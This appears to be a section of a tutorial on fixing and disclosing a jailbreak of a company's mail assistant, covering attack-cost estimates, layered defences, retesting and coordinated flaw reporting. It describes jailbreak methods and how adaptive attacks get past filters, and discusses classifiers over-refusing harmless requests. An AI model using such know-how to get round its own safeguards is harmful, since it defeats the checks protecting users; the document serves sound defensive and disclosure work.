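Bullwinkel and colleagues think security teams should aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, a long enough prompt can elicit it. Training can therefore make jailbreaks harder but not impossible.

If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p independent attempts on average and pays c/p. The fictional story works 20% of the time, so it takes five attempts on average. A filter that reduces the success rate to 0.5% raises the average to 200. If a program makes the attempts at one cent each, the attacker still pays only two dollars on average.

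Monitoring makes the filter much more useful. If the company suspends an account after ten suspicious requests, the attacker's chance of succeeding within those ten is 5% with the filter and 89% without it. An attacker who learns from each failure, or practises on a similar model elsewhere, will succeed more often. Fewer permissions also help by limiting what an attacker gains from a success.

The evidence that layers work in practice is encouraging but indirect. Anthropic protects Fable 5 with safety training, classifiers, access controls and later review of its use. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, an expert's combinations of known techniques produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds for Grok 4.5. The comparison doesn't show which layer made the first two models harder to jailbreak. However, Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report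 a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from Sol.

After the Amazon case, Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use that jailbreak, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). This figure is for a known attack, so it is weak evidence about new ones. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more filters did not solve the underlying problem, although they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

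Filters also block harmless requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. The classifiers block a large fraction of requests that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic's post on the safeguards does not give a refusal rate for harmless requests, or how many hours testers needed to break the model before and after the change.

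The mail assistant's company should measure both how long testers take to break the assistant and how often it refuses ordinary requests. Suppose three testers each broke the old version within two hours. Knowing exactly how the new filter works, they then spend 20 hours each on the new version, and only one succeeds. The testing time per success has risen from at most two hours to about 60. Refusals have also risen, from 4 to 19 per 1,000 ordinary requests. If the staff make 4,000 requests a day, they will see about 60 more refusals daily, which may be more than they will tolerate.

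### Choosing a response to the jailbreak

| Response | Cost | Side effects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Examples, computing time and a new round of tests | The model may refuse harmless requests or lose earlier protections | Adaptive attacks broke all three trained defences that Nasr and colleagues tested |
| Input or output filter | An extra model call for each message | It blocks some harmless mail | Stops simple attacks; 71% or more of adaptive ones got past four filters |
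| Fewer permissions | A code change | Employees do more by hand | Testers can verify the limit without relying on the model |
| Monitoring | Staff time and stored logs | Less privacy, and a response that may come too late | Limits repeated attempts, if someone acts on the alarms |
| Accepting the risk | None at first | The harm remains possible | Reasonable if the output gives an attacker little, as Anthropic judged for Claude's hidden instructions |

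Training might work better if developers kept generating new attacks against the model during training. Nasr and colleagues note that, for image models, only this kind of adversarial training gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it included.

The company had best start with permissions. A programmer can change the mail tool so that every message carries the real name and address of the employee who asked for it. The colleague who receives the payment request then sees who sent it, whatever the model wrote. This part of the repair is ordinary code, so exploit testers can check it with a program in place of the model. A replay is also a reliable regression test for it.

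The company can then add a filter for payment requests and log what the filter blocks. An employee may still get the assistant to write a fake message, but they could have written one themselves, so a manager might accept that risk in writing and set a date to review it.

A retest of the jailbreak could go as follows.

1. Testers repeat the original story at least 14 times. It used to work in 20% of attempts, so if nothing had changed, 14 refusals in a row would happen only about 4% of the time.
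2. They try translations, longer conversations and other fictional settings.
3. Experienced testers learn exactly how the fix works and spend an agreed number of hours on new attacks.
4. They send harmless requests, including genuine payment reminders from the finance department.
5. They repeat the tests for other findings, in case the fix has weakened another protection.
6. They record the model version, settings, hours, attempts and results, and the company reopens the finding whenever the model or the filter changes.

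Human testers should do at least part of the third step. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded on every case. The comparison favours the humans, because there were hundreds of them, but it shows that a finding should not be closed just because an automated attack fails.

Several rounds of attack and repair may be necessary. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe running such "break-fix cycles" on Microsoft's Phi-3 models until the models resisted a wide range of attacks.

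### Reporting a flaw that affects many vendors

The company customarily keeps the details of the server flaw private while the maintainers prepare the fix, usually for a few months at most, and then both may publish them. If a flaw affects several vendors' products, a coordinator can inform them all. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988.

No equivalent system is fully working yet for model flaws, although the same attack often succeeds on several companies' models. In late 2023, researchers found that GPT-3.5 would reveal personal details from its training data when asked to repeat certain words many times. They worked with OpenAI to fix the flaw before publishing it, according to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a reprint of a Wired article. Sinha and colleagues recount that Google later released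 models with the same weakness.

A group of 34 authors proposed a remedy in March 2025. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its main parts:

- Outside researchers would file a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, they would also state how often the outputs appear, which a CVSS score leaves out.
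- Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules, and would pay for flaws in safety as well as security.
- A central body would pass each report to every affected company, and set a date for publication.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, built a tool for reporting AI flaws after surveying 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts. The tool has six required fields and can prepare one report for many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that informing a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. When they released the tool in July 2026, it was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

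Current bug bounties cover jailbreaks unevenly, according to terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only accepted applicants who sign confidentiality agreements can take part. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone may submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. They may also tell other affected companies and publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic.

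Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. Google says it excludes them because they need long-term work across several disciplines, and it refers users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper says he sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave are campaigning for change, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so they have an interest in the outcome. But the published terms they quote support their main complaint, that a researcher who reports a flaw to one company may be unable to warn another about it.

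Confidentiality is more justified here than for the server flaw, because customers can't protect themselves by installing a corrected version. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect unpatchable flaws to need longer disclosure periods and more coordination, especially for open models. As a workable compromise, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping full prompts and harmful outputs secret but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed.

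The mail assistant's company can follow the same rule. It should send its model supplier the full conversation, the model version and settings, and the result of 24 successes in 120 attempts. If the testers have permission to try the story on other suppliers' models and it works there, the company should send those suppliers the report too. A public account needs only the type of story, the harm and the success rate.
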